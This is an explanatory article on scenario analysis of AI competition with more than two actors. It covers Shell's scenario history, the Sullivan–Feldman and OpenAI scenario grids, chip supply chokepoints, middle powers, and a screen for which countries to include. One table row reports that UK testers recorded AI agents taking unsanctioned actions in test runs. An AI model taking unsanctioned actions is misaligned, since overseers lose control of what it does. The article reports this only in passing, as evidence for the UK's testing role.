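# Scenario analysis of AI competition with more than two national and corporate actors

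## What scenario analysis is and who competes in AI

Scenario analysis is a method of planning for an uncertain future. Analysts describe several ways events could unfold, in enough detail for a decision-maker to ask how a plan would fare in each. Armed forces, oil companies and governments have used it since the mid-twentieth century. Researchers now apply it to competition in artificial intelligence, asking who builds the most capable systems, who gets to use them, and how everyone else responds.

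Many of those scenarios have two players, the United States and China. Other governments appear as markets, allies or sources of chips, and companies appear as extensions of their home state. But a Dutch export licence or a decision by the board of a San Francisco company can change what the United States and China are able to do. Scenario analysis with more than two actors is meant to account for such decisions. An actor here is a government, company or group of states that makes its own decisions in the scenario.

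### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, and can later be judged against events. A scenario supposes that the world develops in a certain way, and analysts use it to test whether a plan would still work. It has to be plausible and important, but it need not be the most likely course of events. *The Use of Scenarios*, an early Hudson Institute text on the method, defines scenarios as attempts to describe a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. It rejects using them to make predictions and warns analysts against considering only the most probable cases, because history often takes a course that most observers would have found implausible beforehand.

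Governments that publish AI scenarios also avoid treating them as forecasts. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures without assigning a likelihood to any of them. It leaves out every action the UK government might take, so that officials can test their own policies against each future. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) likewise presents its scenarios as plausible futures, not predictions.

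The practical case for scenario analysis comes from defence planning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. (Language models drafted most of that RAND report; the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) A forecast alone also gives little help to someone who must act. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance does not tell a minister whether a subsidy or an export ban would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues still want to use forecasts when building scenarios, since trends in computing power and investment have some predictive value. These trends limit what a scenario can reasonably assume. For example, a country with no large data centres will not train a leading model next year.

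Unlike a forecast, a single scenario cannot be scored after the fact, and readers can find a vivid scenario far more convincing than its merits justify. Defenders of the method reply that scenarios counter tunnel vision and anchoring, the habit of sticking too close to a first estimate. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, reports that the evidence for this is mixed.

### From RAND to Shell

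Herman Kahn was a physicist and mathematician who joined RAND, the American defence research organisation, in the late 1940s. strategy+business traces scenario analysis to the brief stories he began telling there about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. He later founded the Hudson Institute, according to the institute's *Herman Kahn*. In 1967 he led an exercise there on the world in the year 2000. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, two planners from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, took part, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives.

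Shell's subsequent work is the best-known case in the field. Wack (1985) gives an insider's account in *Scenarios*, and its most useful part concerns a failure. Wack's first attempt, at Shell's French subsidiary, combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise its oil rules or keep them. The four resulting scenarios suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies. A later set for the whole group varied economic growth, oil taxes and the demand for rival fuels, but top managers found nothing in it that they could act on.

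The planners then changed their approach and asked what the oil producers, the consuming countries and the companies each wanted. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so a sensible Iranian government would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. Oil companies' reasoning implied that Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but the Saudi government would then earn more than it could usefully spend. Wack found that no producer had both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend the proceeds. Shell's older plans had assumed that supply would rise with demand. Once his team treated supply as a decision by particular governments, a disruption looked close to certain.

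An unlikely scenario can still be useful, as one of the 1972 scenarios shows. Wack's team wrote the "three miracles" scenario for managers who still expected business as usual. It required large new finds in every oil province at once, producer governments willing to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity. The planners did not believe in it, but they wanted to show managers how much luck the existing plans needed.

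Shell's record was more modest than its reputation. The scenarios of September 1972 put the disruption in 1975, but the embargo came in the autumn of 1973. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after he presented them. *Ghost in a Shell* describes the method's later fame as partly a myth that Wack and his followers built up. It also finds from the archives that Shell also used scenarios to influence Western governments and to look for splits among the oil producers. Harvard Business Review (2013) holds that prediction was never really the point of Shell's scenarios, which is a fair defence but a convenient one. The analysis of producers' motives holds up best, as it correctly predicted the direction of events, though not the date.

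### Four families of method

Analysts now build scenarios in four main ways.

- **Scenario grids** cross two or more uncertain variables and describe the world that each combination would produce. Wack's four French scenarios were a grid of the simplest kind; larger versions start from dozens or hundreds of combinations and discard the inconsistent ones.
- **Written narratives** follow one chain of events, often month by month, so that a reader can see how each decision leads to the next. Their detail makes hidden assumptions easier to spot, but covers only the path the writer chose.
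- **Formal models** express the actors' aims and options as equations or as a computer program and calculate what follows. They show exactly which assumption drives a result, at the price of leaving out whatever the modeller cannot write down.
- **Role-play** gives each actor to a person or a team and lets the players respond to one another. In Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe, the players take the parts of governments and technology companies.

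### Actor or setting

Whichever method they use, analysts have to decide whether to treat each country or company as an actor or as part of the setting. An actor has aims and chooses among several options after seeing what others do. Anything in the setting is represented by a value that may change, but not in response to what anyone wants from it.

A scenario can treat a country with advanced chip factories as part of the setting or as an actor. As part of the setting, the country appears through an assumption such as "chip supply halves in 2028". As an actor, its government could sell to both rivals, stop selling to one of them, or ask for a security guarantee in return for continued supply, which allows outcomes that the first version cannot produce. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, treated Taiwan as part of the setting in its 2024 and 2025 scenario project.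 Its list of drivers includes Taiwan as a possible source of disruption to hardware supply following Chinese action, and that driver does not depend on any choice Taiwan makes. This may be enough for a study of how fast AI advances, but a study of what Taiwan's partners should offer it would also need to consider Taiwan's choices.

The same issue arises with companies, and it predates AI. *Ghost in a Shell* reports that, from the mid-1960s, multinational companies began to see themselves as global actors on a par with states.

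There is also good reason for a scenario to leave out the choices of the government reading it. The Government Office for Science omits British policy because that is what its readers want to test. A scenario written for ministers in London is therefore likely to be incomplete if officials in Seoul use it unchanged.

The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as actors are added. Suppose a scenario records only which pairs of countries are at war. Two countries form one pair, so there are two possibilities. Three countries form three pairs, so there are eight. In general, *n* countries form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair doubles the number of possibilities. One topic in *Polyscene* has 15 pairs, the number that six countries form, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of wars. No planner can read that many scenarios, so most countries and companies will have to stay in the setting,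 and the analyst needs a reason for treating any of them as an actor.

### The AI supply chain

Many of the additional actors a scenario might include are suppliers. Different companies, often in different countries, control the sequence of industrial steps that brings an AI model to its users.

Making AI chips starts with design. Firms such as Nvidia lay out the circuits of processors that perform the huge number of multiplications AI requires, and most of these firms own no factory. In lithography, machines use light to project the circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and for the finest patterns manufacturers depend on equipment from a single company, ASML. In fabrication, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC turns wafers into finished chips in plants that take years to build. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data fast enough to keep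 them busy. Joining processor and memory in one package is a separate, specialised process, which CFG cites as an example of a limit on the supply of AI chips.

Operators then install the chips by the thousand in data centres, which need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. These chips and data centres are usually called compute. Frontier developers, the companies or state programmes at or near the best current level, use compute for training, the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers. The last step is deployment, when the developer or a cloud company runs the finished model for customers. Deployment also uses compute, so a shortage of chips limits both how many people can use a model and how good the next one is.

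A chokepoint is a step that few suppliers control and that is slow to replace. Interruptions take effect at different speeds. If a lithography company stops exporting, the chips already in data centres keep working, and the loss builds up over years. If a cloud provider closes a customer's account, the customer loses access to the model the same day. A scenario that treats both as "supply is cut" will get the timing of everyone's response wrong.

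### Middle powers

Most governments in this chain are neither American nor Chinese. The more influential ones are commonly called middle powers, a term that in its broad sense covers any state other than the United States and China with significant economic, technical or diplomatic weight.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that scholars of international relations have not agreed on a definition of "middle power". Some classify states by material and military capability, others by regional influence, by conduct in international bodies, or by how a state's own diplomats describe it. Writers on AI have tended to use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Schwab and colleagues object that wealth is the wrong test because it excludes Kenya and Nigeria, which are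 drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers. They count as a middle power any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has influence through its market, its region or its rules.

Their test uses a threshold in Californian law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies are estimated to fall below the threshold. One large training run in Paris would take France out of the middle-power category, although its diplomacy, army and electricity supply would not have changed. The broad definition is more practical for scenario work because a country can gain a frontier developer partway through a scenario and still count as a middle power.

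Analysts disagree about how middle powers can influence AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, the analyst Anton Leicht thinks these states cannot realistically constrain frontier developers through domestic law and should concentrate on how AI is deployed. Schwab and colleagues themselves see room for these states to build the practical mechanisms that support international agreements. If Leicht is right, a scenario could realistically let a middle power control access to its own market, but not veto training.

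### How a lead spreads, and when it is decisive

A country or company can come close to the frontier without training a frontier model from scratch. One route is to use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (also called parameters), the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model and modify it, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. With a closed model, customers send requests to a service, and its owner can refuse them.

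Open-weight models can reduce dependence on one country's suppliers while creating dependence on another's. In one scenario from the Government Office for Science, the gap between open and closed systems narrows and middle powers need American suppliers less, but Chinese systems become the default in most other regions and create new security dependencies. How capable an open-weight model must be to matter is a judgement call. CFG set its threshold for a powerful open-weight model at 10²⁷ training operations, ten times the Californian figure.

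The other route is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. This needs far less compute than developing the same abilities independently, and it does not require the stronger model's weights. A frontier developer can therefore lose part of its lead by selling access to its product. It can forbid distillation in its terms of service and watch for suspicious accounts, but a customer who distils is hard to distinguish from one who just asks many questions. The new model usually copies some abilities better than others, so a scenario should not assume that the follower catches up completely.

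Both routes bear on decisive strategic advantage, the idea that gives AI races their urgency. It means a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all other actors. CFG treats a developer as a clear front-runner once it is a year ahead of its competitors, but its working test for decisive strategic advantage is much stricter. AI systems would have to be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance by greatly improving missile defence or by disabling military sites.

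The word "all" in the definition matters when a scenario has more than two players. With only two, beating the rival is the same as beating everyone. If other states also have nuclear weapons, a government that could disarm its main rival would still face their arsenals, and those states would have had time to react as it neared that capability.

Anyone who builds or judges a scenario of AI competition therefore has to work out which countries and companies should be actors, how to represent what they want and what they can do, and whether including them changes the advice that a decision-maker would take from the version with only the United States and China.

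## Starting from a scenario with only the United States and China

To see how a third actor changes a scenario, an analyst needs a version without that actor. In this version, the two-rival baseline, only the United States and China make decisions. The analyst treats everyone else's behavior as fixed, assuming that the Netherlands keeps its present export rules, TSMC keeps filling orders, and American companies do what the US government wants.

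If an analyst skips this step and writes a scenario with six actors in which China ends up two years behind, nobody can tell what caused the gap. It may have been Dutch export policy, an assumption about how fast Chinese chip factories improve, or a choice the analyst made on behalf of South Korea. With a two-country baseline, the analyst can change only the Dutch rules, making them the decision of a government that sees what Washington and Beijing are doing. If China still ends up two years behind and the advice to the reader is the same, the analyst can go back to treating Dutch policy as fixed background.

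The comparison works only if the analyst has written down the fixed assumptions. Two-rival scenarios often leave them unstated, as two published examples show.

### Eight worlds in Foreign Affairs

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Foreign Affairs essay by Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in the US government. They ask three questions, each with two possible answers.

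The first question is whether AI will reach superintelligence, meaning systems that far outpace humans and can improve themselves, or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks, poor at others, and eventually up against limits. The second is how hard it is to catch up. Rivals might copy a breakthrough through theft, distillation or clever training on older hardware, or the breakthrough might depend on chips, data and expertise that they cannot reproduce. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or spending on adoption and expecting to copy later. The answers combine into eight worlds (2 × 2 × 2), each with its own advice for Washington.

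| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, pace development for safety, share access selectively |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for AI-enabled attacks |
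| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide whether to hold back or use a brief lead to build defences |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry steadily; push adoption at home and abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and widely shared gains |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American systems a core of foreign policy |
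| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default infrastructure |

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to test each policy first in the world they think most likely, and then in the worlds where the United States is most exposed, even if those worlds seem unlikely.

Export controls on chips show how useful this can be. If catching up is hard and China is racing, the controls are worth having with or without superintelligence. They lose much of their value if catching up is easy. In that case they might still delay China, but they would be close to useless if China had its own supply of good chips, and with bounded AI they could even hamper the spread of American systems. Two officials who disagree about export controls may therefore be disagreeing about how easy it is to copy a model, which arguing about superintelligence won't settle.

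China is the only government besides the United States whose strategy the matrix considers. Two of the matrix's questions are mainly about technology, although American policy can make catching up harder or easier, and Washington's own choices are what the user is testing. Analysts dispute what China's strategy is. Asked by DW whether China was pursuing AI dominance, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment answered "certainly not"; he thinks it will lead by filling gaps the United States leaves. By contrast, *2028* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. China's strategy could also change partway through a scenario. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost at once if the United States reaches superintelligence first, which would turn World 2 into something much closer to World 1.

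Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that China may not remain the only competitor that matters. If others emerge, they write, the matrix would have to reflect "their racing calculus, as well". Each new racer would add a question and double the number of worlds, to 16 with one newcomer and 32 with two. But this would cover only countries that might train frontier models themselves. A country that makes chipmaking equipment can affect the result without entering the race. In World 1, they call coordination with allies essential to stop China from getting around export controls, yet the matrix has no world in which the allies refuse.

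### OpenAI's grid of compute and adoption

Around the turn of 2026, OpenAI's policy newsletter, *The Prompt*, carried *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, which Brannen wrote for the company's Intelligence & Investigations team. *AI Global Scenario-Planning* starts from the claim that only two countries, the United States and China, can build AI at scale. It looks two years ahead and builds its scenarios on two axes, compute capacity and the adoption of AI at home and abroad. Both axes in the original diagram measure the American position, according to DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*.

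The United States leads on both in "America's AI Century", while China does in "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", after relief from export controls, technical breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown. The other two scenarios are mixed. In "The US Standard", American construction of data centres slows, but American companies still win most of the world's customers through trust, innovation and alliances. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute, but China gains ground on price and customisation and becomes the preferred partner of more and more countries.

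In both mixed cases, buyers outside the two countries, rather than compute, do much to decide who wins the customers. Brannen gives these buyers no aims of their own and proposes to track them through market share by country and region. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front* similarly presents other governments as adopters, which the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI is courting. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Brunswick Review in *A Race for the World* that the contest was zero-sum and that about $175 billion of infrastructure funding would go to projects backed by one country or the other. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that description, since it sells to the same customers.

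Some of those customers avoid choosing a side. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, describe Malaysia and much of Southeast Asia as hedging, courting investment from both sides and using the competition to get better terms. On OpenAI's grid, a hedging government can only shift the adoption score a little. If it were modeled as an actor, it could make its choice depend on what each side offered, and both would have to respond.

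OpenAI's grid and the Foreign Affairs matrix have the same two players, but different new actors would change their results. A government that blocked exports of lithography machines would affect both, since it would make catching up harder and slow the growth of China's compute. A group of countries that bought AI services jointly could substantially change the position on OpenAI's adoption axis without changing the answer to any of Sullivan and Feldman's questions. An analyst who used only their matrix might wrongly conclude that the group did not matter. The baseline therefore has to measure something that the new actor could plausibly change.

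### The case for stopping at two

The strongest reason to limit the scenario to the United States and China is that they already hold so much of the field. In February 2026, Winter-Levy and Leicht put the two countries' combined share at 70 percent of the world's top machine-learning researchers and 90 percent of computing power. The two countries also attract more than twice as much AI investment as all others combined.

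Estimates of each country's share of AI compute depend on the method. The research organisation Epoch AI traces chips through customs records and production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, or about 82 percent together. Epoch AI also measured the performance of known chip clusters as of May 2025 and found about three-quarters in the United States and 15 percent in China, or about 90 percent together. The cluster figure for China may be too low because it covers only systems that researchers could verify, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff advise treating such data as lower bounds. On either estimate, no third country has a share close to that of the United States.

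The United States also leads in models, but China is much closer. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese companies produced 30, twice as many as the year before, according to The Next Web's (2026) account of Stanford University's AI Index. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* lists five for South Korea and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom. By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

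Private AI investment, by contrast, is concentrated in the United States. The Next Web reports that it totaled $285.9 billion there in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China. Quartz adds that the Chinese figure leaves out a great deal of money from government funds. Still, choosing actors by private investment alone would leave only the United States in the scenario.

Other countries would also struggle to catch up soon. The British politician Tom Tugendhat argues in *The Two Empires of AI* that a country needs expertise, energy and capital on a large scale and under its own control. The Gulf states have the energy and capital but lack elite AI expertise. Britain has the expertise but lacks the other two, and he cites the sale of the AI company DeepMind to Google in 2014 as evidence. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own around 15 percent of the world's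 AI compute, Europe around 5 percent and all other countries outside the United States around 11 percent. The United States would own the rest, about 69 percent.

The distribution of AI talent may be less settled. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. That could eventually help other countries, although researchers who stay in places like Toronto or Paris would still need access to chips.

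Limiting the scenario to two countries also has practical advantages. Every extra actor takes time to research and makes the results harder to follow, and weak teams in role-play exercises have barely affected the course of the game. The two-country baseline may well be enough for a question such as which country will have the best model in two years.

### Are two powers more stable than several?

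Adding actors may also change how dangerous a scenario looks. During the Cold War, scholars of international relations debated whether a major war was more likely in a world with two great powers or in one with several.

Kenneth Waltz argued in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964), and later in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. In his account, each of the two knows which rival to watch and cannot rely on others to resist it. Each can also match its rival mainly through its own efforts. Allies help, but losing one does not upset the balance, so a reckless ally is less able to drag its protector into a war. With several great powers, governments have to guess who will side with whom, and may guess wrong. Waltz accepted that two rivals would tend to overreact to each other, but he considered this less dangerous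 than miscalculation.

Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer reached the opposite conclusion in "Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability" (1964). Part of their argument is that a government has less attention for each rival when there are more of them. If it divides its attention equally among the other powers in a system of *n*, each gets 1/(*n* − 1), so a sole rival gets all of it and each of four rivals gets a quarter. They thought that a conflict needs some minimum share of a government's attention, perhaps a tenth, to escalate. More powers also mean more cross-cutting ties, so opponents on one issue may need each other on another. Arms races slow down too, because a state has less reason to assume that a neighbour's new weapons are all meant for it.

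They did not expect this stability to last forever. If powers occasionally disappear and no new ones arise, a system of many powers eventually shrinks to two or one.

Neither argument fully applies to AI. Waltz's depends on great powers being able to do without any particular ally, which is doubtful when both the United States and China need chips or equipment from other countries. Deutsch and Singer's depends on new actors being important enough to take up attention, and adding Canada to a scenario would do little to distract the United States from China. An analyst should therefore specify what a third actor would do, such as divide a rival's attention or become an ally that one side cannot do without, rather than assume that it makes the world safer or more dangerous.

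The Cold War was also stable partly because both sides worked to keep it so. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, credits regular contact between leaders and the openness that came with arms control, which let each side judge the other's intentions and forces. Sullivan said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he thinks the United States and China can compete hard without a conflict, but only with intensive diplomacy. Two governments still need that diplomacy, although they have fewer conversations to manage than five would.

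Even people who consider only the United States and China disagree about whether the two should be equal in AI. ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* welcomes the narrowing gap between them, because any global agreement would need both countries' support. Anthropic fears that a close race would push companies to release models with too little testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It prefers an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also suit its interests as an American AI company.

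### When the baseline is too small

Although compute is concentrated, a scenario can depend on an input that neither rival controls. The analyst can find such inputs by marking every sentence in the baseline that holds only if a third party keeps cooperating.

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ in what American policymakers do. In one, Washington tightens export controls and acts against distillation, and democracies keep a commanding lead. In the other it does not, and Chinese developers catch up. The outcome may also depend on other governments. Anthropic wants tighter limits on the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and it credits the present lead partly to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which answer to their own governments. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

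Enforcement can also depend on third countries. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the processors may have gone through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Anyone who assumes in a baseline scenario that controls work is also making an assumption about what officials in Malaysian ports do.

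The baseline may also treat a government and its companies as one actor when they want different things. Sullivan and Feldman concede that Washington neither owns the leading American developers nor decides what they build. They write that many of these companies prefer enormous training runs to safe deployment or wide adoption, and that some would like to build abroad for looser rules, cheaper energy and more capital. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A scenario that moves "American compute" from one use to another therefore assumes that these companies' managers agree.

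The clearest reason to include more than two countries is that some readers are from other countries. Officials in London cannot choose whether China races, but Winter-Levy and Leicht set out what a country like theirs can choose: align closely with one great power, hedge between the two, or attempt its own frontier programme. Britain appears to have chosen alignment, and in December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over its food safety standards. For World 2, Sullivan and Feldman advise Washington to give its allies secure access to American systems. A British minister would want to know what happens if Washington later attaches conditions to that access, and what Britain could offer or withhold in return.

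## Choosing which other countries to include

Nearly two hundred governments could be added to a scenario that so far includes only the United States and China, but most would not change its ending. To find the exceptions, it works better to start from the outcomes measured in the baseline scenario and look for governments that could change one of them. Wealth and reputation are poor guides to which governments could do so.

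### Six questions for every candidate

The analyst asks whether a country can do any of the following:

1. Build models close to the frontier, and keep doing so after the leaders release their next ones.
2. Withhold a scarce input, such as lithography machines or memory chips, that buyers could not soon get elsewhere.
3. Host large compute, which takes land, capital and enough electricity to train a leading model or run one for millions of customers.
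4. Open or close a market so large that developers would change a product sooner than lose it.
5. Use force or sabotage, from a nuclear threat to a cyberattack on a data centre.
6. Broker an agreement between the rivals, or verify that they are keeping it. This takes technical staff, access to models or sites, and some trust from both sides.

Most rich countries can do at least one of these things to some degree, but a country counts as an actor only if doing so could change an outcome before the scenario ends. The easiest way to check is to write a sentence that names the decision, its effect and the time it takes. For example, "The Dutch government stops ASML from servicing machines in China, and Chinese chip output falls within a year" is specific enough for an engineer to dispute, while "India becomes an AI power" is too vague.

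A country's action can matter only if it takes effect before the scenario ends and before the other countries can find a replacement. If a ban on new lithography machines takes 18 months to reduce chip output, it has no effect in a one-year scenario but could decide what happens in the second half of a three-year one.

For ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, *r* is very long. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) note in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* that Nikon and Canon each tried to develop their own and failed, despite investing billions of dollars. The laser alone has 457,329 unique parts. China makes some less advanced machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, so a ban on selling that type would leave buyers with a partial substitute.

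The sentence also has to name who makes the decision. Export controls in the European Union remain mainly a national matter, as Negele and colleagues point out, so the actor for lithography is the Dutch government, while for market rules it is the EU. Using "Europe" for both would give one actor two powers that no single office holds. A supplier may be unable to use its position to win concessions, because it may depend equally on its customers.

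### Measuring the distance to the frontier

Analysts usually judge whether a country can build near-frontier models by comparing its best model with the world's best on a common set of tests. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, for example, combines several tests into one Intelligence Index. In the autumn of 2026, the highest-ranked model on that index from outside the United States and China was Mistral Large 4, made by the French company Mistral AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

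Large 4 scores 26.0 on version 5.0 of the index, according to Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs and copied the scores on 2 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads that version with 59, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), so the gap is 33 points. A preview of Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2 in October, but that score can't be compared with Gemini's 59 because the two versions use different tests. Subtracting one from the other would give a gap of 21 points, which is more than a third too small.

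Even when two models are scored on the same version, the gap between them depends on which tests that version includes. Large 4 trailed the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by one point on version 4.3.2, and it trails a later build of that model by six points on version 5.

A scenario also needs the gap in months, because its events have dates. To find it, the analyst takes the third country's best score and looks up when a leading developer first reached it. Epoch AI publishes scores with release dates. On its capabilities index, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scores 155.55, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 161.00. If a South Korean company released a model that scored 155.5 in December 2026, and no American model before Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that score, South Korea would be ten months behind. Negele and colleagues estimated in 2025 that European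 models trailed the best American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months, and that Chinese models trailed American ones by three to six months.

These indexes can underrate models that a government has funded for use in its own language. Raschka notes that version 5.0 consists mainly of English text tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, multilingual ability is measured in a separate index that does not count towards the main score. This hardly matters for a scenario about who leads the race, but it matters a good deal for one about whether a ministry in Seoul could do without American models.

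A low overall score can also hide a strong result in one field. Mistral's Large 4 scored 81.7 percent on one test of complete cyber operations, which Mistral calls the highest of any model. Across three cyber tests it scored 50, against 33 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 29 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both American models had declined some of the tasks, so their scores reflect what their developers let the public do with them, which may be much less than the models can do. Mistral had promised to publish the weights by the end of October, which could make France relevant to a scenario about cyberattacks. The analyst should then ask what would change if Mistral did not exist. Probably very little would, since Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights anyone can already download, scored 56 on the same three tests.

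### National model programmes

Several governments are funding their own AI models. In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, including LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to compete for state support in building a domestic model.

The EU has two projects called the Frontier AI Initiative. One is part of a European Commission strategy and consists of competitions whose winners get free time on public supercomputers. The other came out of a Franco-German summit in November 2025. The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories", very large data centres with about 500,000 advanced chips in total, by 2027 or 2028. Negele and colleagues note that OpenAI alone expected to own well over a million by the end of 2025. Britain has a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million.

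These sums are all much smaller than what some analysts think building frontier models would cost. Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can restrain frontier developers by law, and wants a group of allied democracies to build frontier models together. In an interview, he estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion, but only €7 billion of that is new public money.

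Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the judgement that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* calls catching up "likely prohibitive" for individual budgets and proposes that the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia share the cost. A scenario could treat such a club as a single actor, but only once it has a budget and someone with the authority to spend it. Until then, the club's formation is a possible event, and its members still decide separately.

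Many national programmes could succeed without getting near the frontier. A government may want a model that handles its language well, can be used for confidential work, or will keep running if an American company closes the government's account. Such a model would not make the country a contender, but it could change how the country responds to a cut-off. Besides aligning and hedging, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain or sharing sovereignty with other countries. These four routes are a reasonable first list of moves for a country that has passed the screen.

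### The screen applied

The example scenario runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029 and follows three outcomes: the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which other countries can use those models, and whether a crisis between the two governments ends in an attack. The table applies the six questions to eleven candidates. The 2025 figures for supply chains, markets, Emirati chip imports and Indian graduates come from Negele and colleagues. A country on the reserve list is part of the setting until a stated event makes it an actor.

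| Candidate | What it could do | Evidence | Place in this scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Withhold lithography machines | ASML is the only maker of EUV machines (2025) | Actor |
| Taiwan | Withhold processors | TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors (2025) | Actor |
| South Korea | Withhold memory chips; build models | World leader in high-bandwidth memory (2025); five notable models (2025) | Actor, because of memory |
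| Japan | Withhold equipment and materials | Export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 | Actor if the plan needs tighter controls |
| United Arab Emirates | Host compute; supply capital | Planned imports of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year (2025) | Actor |
| Saudi Arabia | Host compute; supply capital | US approval for up to 35,000 advanced chips (November 2025) | Reserve list |
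| European Union | Open or close a market | About 440 million consumers and 17 percent of world GDP (2025) | Actor |
| France | Build models | Mistral Large 4 at 26, leader at 59 (November 2026) | Reserve list |
| India | Open or close a market; supply talent | More than 1.4 billion people; its graduates make up 13 percent of Germany's AI workforce (2025) | Reserve list |
| United Kingdom | Test models and verify agreements | State testers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten test runs (July 2026) | Actor if the rivals negotiate |
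| Russia | Use force or sabotage | One of the two largest nuclear arsenals; attack on a satellite network (February 2022) | Actor |

Countries in the chip supply chain are the easiest to justify including, since the first outcome depends directly on how much compute each rival can get. The Dutch government has already changed that access once. Under American pressure, it blocked exports of EUV machines to China and later restricted some older types, which Negele and colleagues say significantly slowed Chinese chipmaking. South Korea's AI models alone would not justify including it, but it qualifies because SK Hynix and Samsung, together with the American company Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

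Japan is a harder case because whether it needs to be an actor depends on the plan being tested. Its companies make machines for coating, etching and cleaning wafers, and many of the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography. After the United States tightened its controls on China, Japan introduced its own. If the plan only needs Japan to keep those rules, the analyst can treat them as a fixed part of the scenario. If it relies on further restrictions, as Anthropic's proposal for tighter limits on sales and servicing does, Japan would have to agree to them, and it might not.

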